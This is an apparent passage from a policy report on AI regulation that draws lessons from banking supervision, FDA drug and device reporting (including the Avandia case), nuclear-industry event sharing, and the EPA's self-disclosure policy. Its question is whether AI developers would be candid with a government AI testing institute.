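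Agarwal and colleagues considered whether the two kinds of examiner might be playing "good cop/bad cop", with bankers confiding in the state examiner because they fear the federal one, so that supervisors as a group learn more. They thought this unlikely because state examiners often reversed federal downgrades and were most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when careful supervision would have been most useful. The practitioners they consulted knew of no extra information that banks had disclosed because of the arrangement. This testimony is informal, but the practitioners would probably have noticed such disclosures.

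The state examiners' leniency seems to have come from concern for local jobs and a lack of money and skilled staff, not from hopes of working for the banks. States whose examiners were more lenient than federal ones also had more bank failures. A government AI institute might face similar pressure to be lenient if ministers were counting on AI companies to invest in the country. The parallel is limited because the banks in the study were mostly small and had all received good ratings at their previous examination.

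In *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, Costello, Granja and Weber (2019) studied American commercial banks from 2001 to 2010, concentrating on errors that had overstated banks' capital, according to Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?* Strict regulators were more likely to make banks correct their call reports. The effect was strongest before economic downturns and at banks with riskier assets, where a regulator worried about panic might have preferred to keep quiet.

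A correction also shows that the bank's original report was wrong. *Financial statements and reality*, an earlier study of call report revisions, found that banks with new or emerging difficulties often understated them significantly, intentionally or not, and that examinations did much to uncover them. Examiners seem to compensate for banks' lack of candor more than they make banks candid.

The strongest banking evidence that tighter supervision reduces candor comes from what banks told investors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Banking Regulation on Voluntary Disclosures* reports that large American banks became less likely to issue earnings forecasts containing bad news after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened their supervision. The study compared changes at large banks with changes at others, so a general shift in the economy is unlikely to explain the result. But the law also led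 to the publication of new information about large banks, including stress-test results, which may have made forecasts less useful. And a bank that tells investors less may still tell its supervisor as much as before, because the supervisor keeps what it learns confidential and can demand the documents.

### Reporting too much

Requiring firms to report can also make them report so much that the reports lose their value. American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a customer is laundering money. The authorities can fine a bank for failing to report a suspicious transfer, but not for reporting an innocent one. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows that large fines can then make banks file more reports but give investigators less information.

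Suppose, in an invented example based on his model, that 1% of transfers are money laundering and a bank's monitoring classifies 90% of transfers correctly. Out of 10,000 transfers, the monitoring flags 1,080 as suspicious, including 90 of the 100 that are laundering. If the bank reports only the flagged transfers, one report in 12 leads to a launderer. Suppose also that each report costs the bank $50 to write and that investigators catch 10% of the laundering it doesn't report. On average, the bank saves money by reporting a flagged transfer if the fine for unreported laundering is more than $6,000. Only about 1 in 900 unflagged transfers is laundering, but if the fine is more than about $446,000, the bank saves money by reporting those too. It then reports all 10,000 transfers, and investigators are no better informed than if it had reported none.

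Takáts's 2006 draft suggests lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, so that they have a reason to be selective. It also offers some evidence that American banks were already reporting defensively. Fines had risen, with AmSouth Bank paying $50 million, and banks had filed more reports, but prosecutions for money laundering had fallen. Changes in police priorities could also explain the fall.

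Banks filed about 62,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996, the year the system began. In the 2023 fiscal year, the Treasury received about 4.6 million, though by then many other kinds of business also filed them. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, surveyed 19 large banks about their reports for 2017 and found that law enforcement followed up on about 4% of them at the typical bank. That figure understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search the database of reports without contacting the bank.

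In Italy, inspections seem to have improved banks' reporting of suspicious transactions. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares banks before and after on-site inspections, using confidential data from the central bank and the anti-money-laundering authority. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authority followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. An inspector can look at how a bank decides what to report, whereas a fine for each missed case mainly encourages the bank to report everything.

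A bank admits nothing about itself when it reports a customer, unlike when it reports that its own loans are riskier than it claimed. Both kinds of report could occur under a single AI law. A developer might send the government thousands of reports about users who asked suspicious questions but say little about a flaw in its own model that could delay a launch.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors may also know about a problem and fail to act. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

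The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its own supervision, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, found that Silicon Valley Bank had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. In April 2022, the bank responded by changing its model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits. This lowered the measured risk without the bank selling any bonds. It is a clear example of the behaviour that the studies of larger banks detected statistically, except that Silicon Valley Bank was trying to satisfy its own limits.

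The supervisors knew a good deal about the bank's weaknesses. When it failed, SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In late 2021 examiners had issued six findings about how it managed liquidity (its ability to pay customers who want their money back), but they still rated its liquidity satisfactory. They had also decided to lower its rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they did so. Barr concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's vulnerabilities, and that when they did find problems, they didn't make the bank fix them quickly enough. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. (Barr was reviewing his own institution, and Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, called for an independent review as well.)

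SVB's published accounts showed how far its bonds had fallen in value, but the rules let it leave unrealised losses out of its regulatory capital. Selling the bonds would have made those losses count. Fuster, Paligorova and Vickery (2026) found in *Underwater* that American banks systematically avoided selling bonds at a loss in 2022 and 2023, especially if they could exclude unrealised losses from their capital.

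Depositors and investors could not see the 31 findings because they were confidential supervisory information. If the Fed had published them a year earlier, the bank might have come under pressure to fix its problems, or its customers might have fled sooner. The main drawback of using secrecy to encourage openness is that the public has to trust supervisors to act on what they learn, and usually finds out whether they did only after a failure. AISI's confidentiality agreements create the same problem. A developer could tell AISI about a serious flaw and release the model anyway, and outsiders would not know that the government had been warned.

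### The dispute over supervision since 2025

Bowman replaced Barr as the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025. Under Bowman, the Fed told its examiners that autumn to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on a bank's procedures and paperwork. In October 2025 two other federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed a rule that would largely reserve formal findings for problems that could cause a bank material financial harm. Examiners could still raise smaller concerns as suggestions, which the bank would be free to ignore.

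Supporters of these changes argue that minor defects in documentation had distracted examiners. They are mainly concerned with burden and focus, but the changes could also make bank managers more candid, because a manager who mentions a small weakness would have less reason to fear that it will become a formal finding. Bardach and Kagan's good inspector similarly overlooks trivial violations to get cooperation on serious ones.

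Barr, who remained a governor, warned that examiners would find it harder to act on problems before they turned into losses. SVB supports his concern, because its poor risk management was visible well before most of the damage. The rotation study also gives it some support, since banks recorded more of their bad loans under examiners who were quicker to downgrade them. But neither case settles whether bankers would tell a less threatening examiner more, because examination files record what managers disclosed and what examiners found, but not what managers considered mentioning and withheld.

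## Drugs and devices: how complete mandatory safety reports are

Omissions are somewhat easier to detect in drug companies' reports than in what bank managers tell examiners, because drug companies describe the same trials to different audiences. The law requires them to give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the full results, but for decades they could largely choose what to tell doctors and investors. Researchers can compare the two accounts to see what companies leave out when disclosure is voluntary.

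### What companies must submit

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it sends the FDA its animal results and a protocol, which fixes in advance who will take part in the trial, what dose they will get and which measurement will determine whether the drug worked. The FDA has 30 days to object and can stop the trial. Once the trial is running, the company must report within 15 days any serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or within seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening.

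To sell a drug, a company files an application with full reports of its studies, including the ones that failed. It also submits data on individual patients, so FDA statisticians can repeat the company's analysis and try others. FDA inspectors visit some of the clinics that ran the trials and compare the patients' records with the company's data.

The duties continue after approval. About 85% of reports of suspected side effects go to drug companies, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A company must forward the serious and unexpected ones to the FDA within 15 days, even if it doubts that its drug caused them. It can investigate afterwards and send a follow-up. It also files periodic summaries of side effects and an annual report that lists its continuing studies of the drug.

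Makers of medical devices in the United States usually have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a 2026 comparison of five authorities, gives shorter limits of 10 days for deaths in the European Union and 24 hours in China.

### Meetings with a regulator that can say no

A company developing a drug may also ask to meet the FDA's reviewers, typically before the first human trial, before the large final trials and before it applies for approval. The company sends its questions with background data. The reviewers usually answer in writing before the meeting, and they write official minutes afterwards. Under FDA regulations, these meetings should involve "free, full, and open communication" about scientific and medical questions.

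Companies ask for thousands of such meetings a year, although no law obliges them to and the FDA can refuse to let them sell the product. Its power to refuse is a large part of why they ask. A final trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, and a company would rather learn in advance that the FDA won't accept the design. It can even get the FDA's written agreement to a design, which the agency may abandon later only if a substantial scientific problem comes to light. (In the trust experiments, a minimum stopped discouraging people once it bound both sides, and this agreement does bind both sides.)

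AI developers might have a similar reason to talk to a regulator with hold power, since they would want to know which evaluations it would accept before spending weeks on them. But these meetings are more formal than AISI's daily conversations with developers. Regulatory specialists draft the company's questions and can avoid a subject, and everyone present knows the minutes will go into the file. The meetings show that companies will seek advice from a regulator that can block them, but they are weaker evidence that a scientist would mention a worry she could have kept to herself.

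### What companies told the FDA and what they told everyone else

In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, and his colleagues compared the agency's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the articles in medical journals. The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive, which means that the drug clearly beat a placebo on the measurement chosen in advance. Nearly all of those trials appeared in journals. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the results of 23 trials remained unpublished, and almost all of these were disappointing. Other trials that the FDA had judged failures or doubtful appeared in journals as successes. As a result, 94% of the trials in the journals appeared successful, and the drugs looked about a third more effective than they did in the FDA's data.

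Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Half of the 30 trials were positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately. Journals accurately reported 7 of the other 15, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six of the remaining eight, including five trials of vilazodone, never appeared in a journal.

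The last two were trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, and both had failed. They appeared in a single article that combined their results and used a different method to account for patients who dropped out, which made the combined result look like a success. This would not have persuaded the FDA, which judged each trial by its main analysis.

Between the two groups of drugs, Congress passed a 2007 law that made companies register their trials and post the results, and leading journals began to refuse unregistered trials. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major role in the improvement, though they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have achieved much of it anyway. The second group is also small. Still, public reporting became more honest as companies lost some of their freedom to choose what to disclose, whereas the candor claim would lead us to expect less honest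 reporting.

These studies treat the FDA's files as complete, so they can't detect a trial that a company also hid from the FDA. Hiding one would be difficult because the agency normally receives the protocol before the trial begins. Journals are partly responsible for the missing articles, since editors prefer positive results.

Press releases are a clearer test because companies write them. When the FDA decides not to approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a letter listing the reasons. In a 2015 study, Peter Lurie and other FDA staff compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The letters contained 687 statements about what was wrong, and the press releases matched 93 (14%). Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, but only one company mentioned this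 in its press release.

Companies disclose just as little when the FDA finds an application too deficient to review. In *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), also FDA staff, studied 103 letters refusing such applications. Companies disclosed receiving 16 of the letters and revealed only 35 of the 644 reasons the FDA gave.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of its rejection letters, all for drugs it later approved. That September it released 89 more, including letters about drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. Researchers could eventually use this change to test whether publicity makes companies guarded. If it does, companies will probably request fewer meetings or ask less revealing questions. Their applications will probably change much less, because the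 law prescribes the contents.

Legal requirements do not always ensure that the FDA has accurate data before it approves a drug. In March 2019 AveXis, a subsidiary of Novartis, learned that someone had manipulated data from animal tests of its gene therapy, Zolgensma. The FDA approved Zolgensma in May without knowing this, and AveXis told the agency in late June. Novartis said that it had wanted to finish its own investigation first, but telling the FDA earlier could also have delayed the launch. The FDA concluded that the results in patients still supported the drug and left it on the market.

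### Late and missing reports

Regulators need reports in time to act on them, and several groups of researchers have checked how well companies and universities meet their deadlines. Their record was worst for posting trial results. Since 2017, sponsors of most drug and device trials have had to post a summary of results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of the trial's main completion date. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 41% of the trials by the deadline and for 64% by the time of the study. Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals did.

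The government can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day of delay, but it had fined nobody by then. Turner and colleagues estimated the uncollected fines at more than $5 billion and blamed a lack of political will. The duty has also covered more trials since February 2020, when a federal court ruled that the law applies to trials from 2007 to 2017 too.

Trial results missing from the registry are sometimes published in a journal. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017, not all of which the law covered. Only 46% had a results summary in the registry, but 69% had a journal article.

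Reporting is worse without a legal duty. In October 2020, 30 British universities had 1,468 overdue trials with no summary results in the American registry, and the law applied to only four of those trials, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. About nine in ten of the universities' trials that had reached the one-year mark lacked summary results, compared with just over a third in DeVito's sample, where the law applied. The comparison is rough because DeVito's sample includes companies, but it suggests that even an unenforced legal duty gets more results reported than voluntary reporting does.

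Drug companies do much better at forwarding side-effect reports. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) analysed 1.6 million reports from 2004 to 2014. Companies sent about 90% of them within the 15-day limit. They sent 160,383 late, about 40,500 of which involved a death, according to BioPharma Dive.

Companies were late more often when the patient had died, perhaps because they were reluctant to report deaths or because they spent longer checking those reports. Kenneth Getz, a researcher at Tufts University, warned that speed should not come before accuracy. But the rules let a company report first and investigate later, so checking is a weak excuse for missing the deadline.

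Device makers were slower. A 2025 study in the *BMJ* by Alexander Everhart and colleagues covered 4.43 million reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% on time, 4.5% between one and six months after learning of the event, and 9.1% more than six months after. BMJ Group announced in *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* that more than 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline, but that total includes 685,094 with a missing or invalid date, some of which may have been on time.

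More than half of the late device reports came from three manufacturers and concerned 13 devices. This looks more like trouble at a few companies than a general habit of concealment. Device makers were demonstrably late with about 7% of reports of deaths and 14% of reports of malfunctions, so they did not hold back deaths in particular. But they were late more often with high-risk devices (22%) than with low-risk ones (7%).

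These figures cover only reports that eventually arrived, so they leave out any that companies never sent. They also don't measure how useful the reports are. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, a study of 943 reports about devices that use AI, found that much information was missing from key fields.

The FDA can withdraw approval of a drug if its maker doesn't report side effects, but Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, has urged it to begin using that power. Drug companies therefore also face mild enforcement, so enforcement doesn't explain why they meet their deadline so much more often than trial sponsors do. Organisation probably matters more, because drug companies have departments to process side-effect reports and FDA inspectors check their work, whereas a university scientist may have no help and expect no inspection. Frontier AI developers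 are few and rich, so they could set up such departments if a law required prompt incident reports. The government could easily avoid one of the FDA's problems by refusing any report that doesn't state when the developer learned of the incident.

### Avandia

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) withheld information about its diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) from the FDA for years, even though the law required GSK to report it. The FDA approved the drug in May 1999, and by 2006 its worldwide sales were nearly $3.4 billion a year.

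John Buse, a diabetes specialist at the University of North Carolina, warned the FDA and several medical conferences in 1999 that Avandia might harm the heart. Company executives called him a "renegade" in emails, complained to his superiors and threatened to sue, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010). (The executive who telephoned his superiors denied that he had meant to intimidate him.)

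GSK's own evidence then began to suggest the same thing. In 2004, advisers to one of its trials noticed ten cases of reduced blood flow to the heart among patients taking Avandia and five among those taking a placebo, too few to prove anything. In 2005, GSK combined the results of its trials, which had 11,586 patients, and found a 29% higher risk of such problems with Avandia. In 2006, it repeated the analysis with 14,237 patients and found a 31% higher risk.

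The FDA received the larger analysis in August 2006, but the public heard little about the danger until May 2007, when Steven Nissen, a cardiologist, published a study of 42 trials that found a 43% higher risk of heart attack. He had asked GSK for data on individual patients but refused its condition that a GSK statistician do the analysis. Instead, he relied largely on summaries that GSK had to post on its website under a 2004 legal settlement with the state of New York over another drug.

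A reviewer for the journal leaked Nissen's study to GSK before publication. A company statistician examined it and reported "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings as presented". GSK still disputed the study publicly and pointed to its own trial, RECORD, though it had known for years that RECORD was unlikely to settle the question. The trial's planners had expected 11% of patients a year to have one of the heart problems or other events it counted, but only about 3.5% did. With so few events, even a real increase in risk could easily look like chance.

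FDA inspectors examined GSK's records from August to November 2007. GSK had left 11 studies of Avandia out of its annual reports between 2001 and 2007, and the FDA had no record of nine others until GSK sent a corrected report in September 2007, during the inspection. The FDA sent GSK a warning letter in March 2008 and said it could refuse to approve new GSK products until the company fixed its reporting, according to Fierce Pharma's *GSK rebuked for missing Avandia reports*.

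GSK replied that the omitted studies raised no new safety concerns, and that the FDA already had all the information when it added a heart-attack warning to the drug in November 2007. The FDA agreed that it had received data from some of the studies in other documents. GlaxoSmithKline (2008) also pointed out that the inspectors had found nothing wrong with its reports on individual patients. That is plausible, because a missing report about a patient's heart attack is fairly easy to discover when the patient's doctor knows about it and can tell the FDA directly. Few people outside the company can notice that a study is missing from a list in an annual report.

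In July 2012 GSK agreed to plead guilty to three crimes, including failing to report data on Avandia to the FDA. The missing data included two studies that GSK had done because European regulators were worried about the drug's effect on the heart, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*. The fine for this crime was $242.6 million, about 7% of Avandia's sales in 2006 alone. GSK also paid $657 million to settle civil claims that it had misled doctors about the drug's safety. A five-year agreement with the government required GSK to be able to take back executives' bonuses if they or their subordinates committed serious misconduct.

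By then Avandia had almost disappeared from the market. In September 2010 the European Medicines Agency recommended withdrawing it, and the FDA severely restricted its use. The case against the drug later weakened when independent experts re-examined the patient records from the RECORD trial and found no clear increase in heart attacks, which led the FDA to lift most of its restrictions in 2013. Avandia makes heart failure more likely, but researchers still disagree about its other heart risks.

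Critics of mandates can cite Avandia to show that a company under a legal duty may file incomplete reports for years. But GSK was no more open with people who had no power over it, such as Buse, Nissen and the doctors who prescribed the drug. The FDA discovered the full extent of the omissions through its power to inspect. Without that power, a tester such as AISI would have had to wait for GSK to disclose them.

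Like Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, the FDA was slow to act on a serious warning sign. It had GSK's analysis for nine months before Nissen published his own.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

The FDA has the protocol for a registered trial, so if the company never reports the results, a reviewer can notice and ask what happened. AI developers run many evaluations, often informally, and nobody outside the company has a list of them. Legislators could require developers to tell AISI which dangerous abilities they will test for, and how, before they begin. This would expose tests that a developer dropped or redesigned after a bad result. But much of what testers most want to know comes from expert red-teaming, and nobody can specify in advance which attacks the experts will try.

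Even with a complete list, a government tester would have less to check than an FDA statistician, who has data on each patient and can discover that the company counted a heart attack as something milder. An AI tester with the transcripts of an evaluation could discover that the developer had scored a dangerous answer as harmless. But transcripts can't reveal weak elicitation, so the tester also needs access to the model. With that access, AI testers can rerun a test in days, whereas the FDA can't repeat a trial with thousands of patients.

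RECORD resembles an AI evaluation done with little effort, since both can produce a reassuring result by being too weak to find the problem. In December 2008, after the dispute over Avandia, the FDA set a standard for how sensitive such trials had to be. Makers of new diabetes drugs had to show before approval that their drug was very unlikely to raise the risk of serious heart problems by more than 80%, and usually had to lower that limit to 30% with further trials. A company could no longer present an inconclusive trial as good news. AI regulators would find it harder to set an equivalent standard, because nobody can yet measure how well a test elicited a model's capabilities. They could at least require a minimum effort, such as fine-tuning the model and giving it tools, which would also make it harder for developers to avoid bad news by testing less.

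The most important difference is that a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. Before approval, the company has to prove that its drug works and is safe enough, so a missing study can keep the drug off the market. After approval, the FDA has to find a reason to act, and a company can only lose by reporting bad news. GSK's omissions from its reports on Avandia all came after approval.

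American and British developers can release a model without a government tester's permission, so they are always in the position of a drug company after approval. If a law only required them to report what they know, that would not change, and the Avandia case suggests that some bad news would arrive late or never. A law that let a regulator hold back a release would give developers a strong reason to hand over whatever the regulator needed to make its decision. The Boeing and AveXis cases suggest that it would also give them a reason to hide bad news. The FDA limits that danger with protocols, patient data and inspections. Without similar checks, an AI regulator would be relying on developers to be candid when they had the most to lose from it.

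## Nuclear power and pollution: voluntary disclosure beside a regulator with powers

Voluntary disclosure has lasted alongside legal power in nuclear and pollution regulation, as it has in banking. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can demand a nuclear plant's records, fine its operator and order a reactor to shut down. Operators must report some events to it within hours. Yet since the early 1980s the industry has also sent the NRC frank reports that no law requires. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also has strong powers to enforce federal pollution law, and it still persuades companies to report their own violations.

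### How nuclear operators share their mistakes

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 began much like an incident at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, when a relief valve also stuck open. The Ohio operators recovered in time, but nobody made sure that operators elsewhere learned from the incident. Later in 1979 the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose members include every nuclear plant operator in the United States.

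INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including people from other companies' plants. The team watches operators and maintenance crews, interviews them, and gives the plant's managers a confidential report and a grade. NRC staff can read the report at the plant, but they don't normally keep a copy.

INPO also studies individual events. If a pump fails in an unexpected way, for example, INPO's analysts ask the plant's employees what happened, work out whether it could happen elsewhere and send a report to the other operators. INPO has shared these reports with the NRC since 1982, according to *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, a 1991 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In return, the NRC agrees not to pass them on without INPO's consent.

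An employee who admits a mistake is therefore talking to an industry body that can't fine anyone, much as American pilots report to NASA instead of the FAA. But her protection is weaker than a pilot's, because the NRC will see the event report and can demand the plant's records.

Nuclear operators also have unusual reasons to be open with each other. Many sell electricity in different regions, and a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers may share that fear, but they compete for the same customers and staff. A candid report about an unreleased model could help a rival.

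### The *Critical Mass* case

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC for INPO's event reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing an exemption for confidential commercial information, and the group sued. Judges argued for the next eight years about whether the government needed to promise secrecy for reports it could have demanded.

Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled for the NRC in 1986. He accepted that the NRC could compel INPO's members to produce the reports, but he preferred that they supply them voluntarily rather than "under compulsion in circumstances less conducive to candor, accuracy, and timeliness". His reasoning is nearly the same as the candor claim. A panel of appeal judges held that his opinion was not enough, and that because the NRC could compel production, it had to show that reports obtained that way would be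 less useful.

The lower court ruled for the NRC a second time, partly because releasing the reports would create "antagonism", according to the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1991). The appeals panel reversed that decision too, and asked for testimony from working-level employees on whether secrecy affected their willingness to talk to INPO's analysts. Their answers would have been some of the most direct evidence available on the question. But the full appeals court withdrew the panel's ruling and in 1992 decided the case, seven votes to four, without that testimony.

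The D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) set different tests for the two kinds of information:

- If the law compelled a company to supply the information, the government could keep it secret only if publication would probably impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information in future, or cause the company substantial competitive harm.
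- If the company volunteered commercial or financial information, the government could keep it secret as long as the company would not customarily release it to the public.

The court had used its test for compelled information since 1974, but its test for volunteered information was new and much easier to meet. The judges reasoned that a company under a legal duty has to go on supplying information even if the government publishes it, so the government's main concern is whether the information stays reliable. A company that volunteers information can stop, and the judges thought it "a matter of common sense" that publication would put the supply at risk.

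Their argument is about what government does with information, not whether it has the power to demand it. The NRC had that power throughout, and INPO kept sending the reports. The court accepted that publicity can make compelled information less accurate, but it didn't find that compulsion alone does.

The campaign group also alleged that the NRC had planned to expand compulsory reporting greatly, but dropped the plan when INPO offered to run a voluntary system and share the results. The court answered that freedom of information law doesn't require an agency to use its powers in the way that would make the most information public. If the allegation is true, INPO shared its reports partly to avoid a mandate, and AI developers may be cooperating with government testers partly for the same reason.

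Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, wrote the dissent. She pointed out that the reports, and the NRC's response to them, would help the public judge how well the NRC was doing its job. She also objected that a company could now make information confidential just by withholding it long enough to establish a custom. Among other examples, she cited a case about silicone breast implants in which the FDA had tried to withhold animal tests and surveys of complaints that a company had volunteered. A judge had ordered their release under the old test, and Ginsburg warned that companies and agencies would fight harder under the new one to keep such unfavourable results secret.

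The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, and the Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993) explained the two standards to federal agencies. A company's lawyers then had a sound reason to volunteer a document rather than wait for a legal demand, because a volunteered document would be harder for journalists to obtain.

### What the Supreme Court changed in 2019

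A later case removed most of that advantage. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture for information about shops in the national food-stamp programme. The lower courts ordered the department to release it because disclosure would not cause the shops substantial competitive harm, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*.

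The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2019. It held that commercial or financial information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A company no longer has to show substantial competitive harm, as Akin Gump's *Confidential Commercial or Financial Information Is Exempt from FOIA* (2019), a law firm's summary, explains. (Ginsburg, by then a Supreme Court justice, joined a partial dissent.)

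This holding retains the emphasis in *Critical Mass* on what a company customarily keeps private, but it protects compelled information as well as volunteered information. The Court left open whether information can be confidential if the government has given no assurance of privacy.

Congress could therefore require developers to report to CAISI, and CAISI could promise to keep the reports private, with little loss of protection for the reports under freedom of information law. The courts treated INPO's safety reports as commercial information, so developers' test results would probably qualify too. Congress could make this protection more certain by writing it into the statute, as it did for aviation safety data that is submitted voluntarily.

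### The EPA's offer to companies that report themselves

Companies know far more about their own pollution than the EPA does. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, give the example of Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks at its Texas facilities. But a company that looks for violations creates evidence against itself. In several well-known cases, companies such as the brewer Coors in Colorado told regulators about violations they had discovered and received significant fines.

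State legislatures responded to the resulting complaints. By August 2001, 25 states had made companies' environmental audits privileged, which limits their use as evidence in court, and 21 had given companies some immunity for violations they reported. The EPA thought these laws went too far and threatened to take back regulatory authority from states that passed them.

The EPA's own Audit Policy, which dates from 1995, is narrower. The EPA divides a fine into two parts. One part recovers what the company gained by breaking the rules, such as the money it saved by not buying a filter. The other part, called the gravity component, is the punishment. The policy reduces only the gravity component, so the company still has to give up its gains. The EPA waives the whole gravity component if the company discovers the violation through a systematic audit and meets the policy's other conditions.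 It waives 75% if the company meets those conditions but discovers the violation in some other way.

The main conditions are that:

- the company reports the violation within 21 days of discovering it, before the government or a plaintiff prompts it to;
- it corrects the violation within 60 days, takes steps to prevent another and cooperates with the EPA;
- the violation is not part of a repeated pattern, and has not caused serious harm or threatened to;
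- the company did not discover it through monitoring that a law, permit or court order required.

Under the policy as the EPA revised it in 2000, an investigation at one of a company's facilities does not automatically disqualify a disclosure about another (FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin* describes the issue). An inspection at one plant can therefore frighten a company into checking its others while it can still get relief for what it finds.

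The condition about required monitoring excludes many emissions violations. If a power station's permit requires it to measure sulphur dioxide continuously and the monitor records too much, the operator gets no relief for reporting it, because it had to take the measurement anyway. The EPA would be giving up a fine and learning nothing extra. It reserves leniency for companies that find violations through checks the law didn't require.

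An AI law could use the same principle by giving developers some leniency for reporting flaws they discovered through additional testing, but none for reporting the results of required tests. Developers would then be less likely to stop at the required tests. However, whenever legislators made another test mandatory, developers would lose leniency for reporting its findings, which would strengthen their incentive to run it badly.

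### Whether inspections encourage disclosure

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel used data on who used the Audit Policy to study how enforcement affected companies' willingness to report themselves. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if the EPA had singled them out for special scrutiny. In one such campaign, the EPA urged small steel mills to report their violations before it and the states began inspecting more mills. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short 2007) concludes from this research and similar studies that companies are most likely to report themselves when they fear getting caught.

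*Turning Themselves In*, an earlier paper about the same programme, also found that larger facilities disclosed more. It found some evidence that state immunity laws encouraged disclosure, but none that audit privilege laws did. The privilege result doesn't fit well with the reasoning in *Critical Mass*, which implies that a promise to protect internal documents should have made companies more open. But state privilege laws don't bind the EPA when it enforces federal law, so companies may have expected little protection from them.

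Inspectors also tend to visit facilities they suspect, and those facilities may have more violations to report. The correlation between inspections and disclosure could therefore overstate the effect of inspections.

One study, however, found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions increased disclosure. It compared the 551 companies that used the Audit Policy in the 1999 and 2000 fiscal years with 551 randomly chosen companies that the EPA had caught breaking the law in the same period. Because the comparison companies had all been caught, regulators were probably paying them more attention than they pay to an ordinary company, which would make any effect of inspections harder to detect. Another study, of hazardous-waste facilities, found, as Short and Toffel did, that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose.

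On balance, fear of inspection seems to encourage companies to report their own violations, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Bardach and Kagan warned that managers stop mentioning problems to inspectors who punish them too rigidly. The pollution studies are consistent with this warning, because the Audit Policy offers companies leniency in return for their reports. Inspections may have worked well only alongside that offer.

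Companies may also hope that a disclosure will lead to fewer inspections. The EPA doesn't promise this, but Toffel and Short found that regulators reduced scrutiny of facilities that had disclosed violations under the Clean Air Act, especially those with good records. The hazardous-waste study also found fewer later inspections, but in that study facilities with poor records benefited more.

### How serious the disclosed violations were

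The EPA used to cite the number of disclosures as a sign of success. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico examined what these organisations had disclosed.

The EPA's files on 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999 contained about 3,400 violations. Its ordinary enforcement records for the same years included about 19,700 violations in administrative cases alone. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations that companies disclosed, but only 17% of those the EPA found through its standard procedures.

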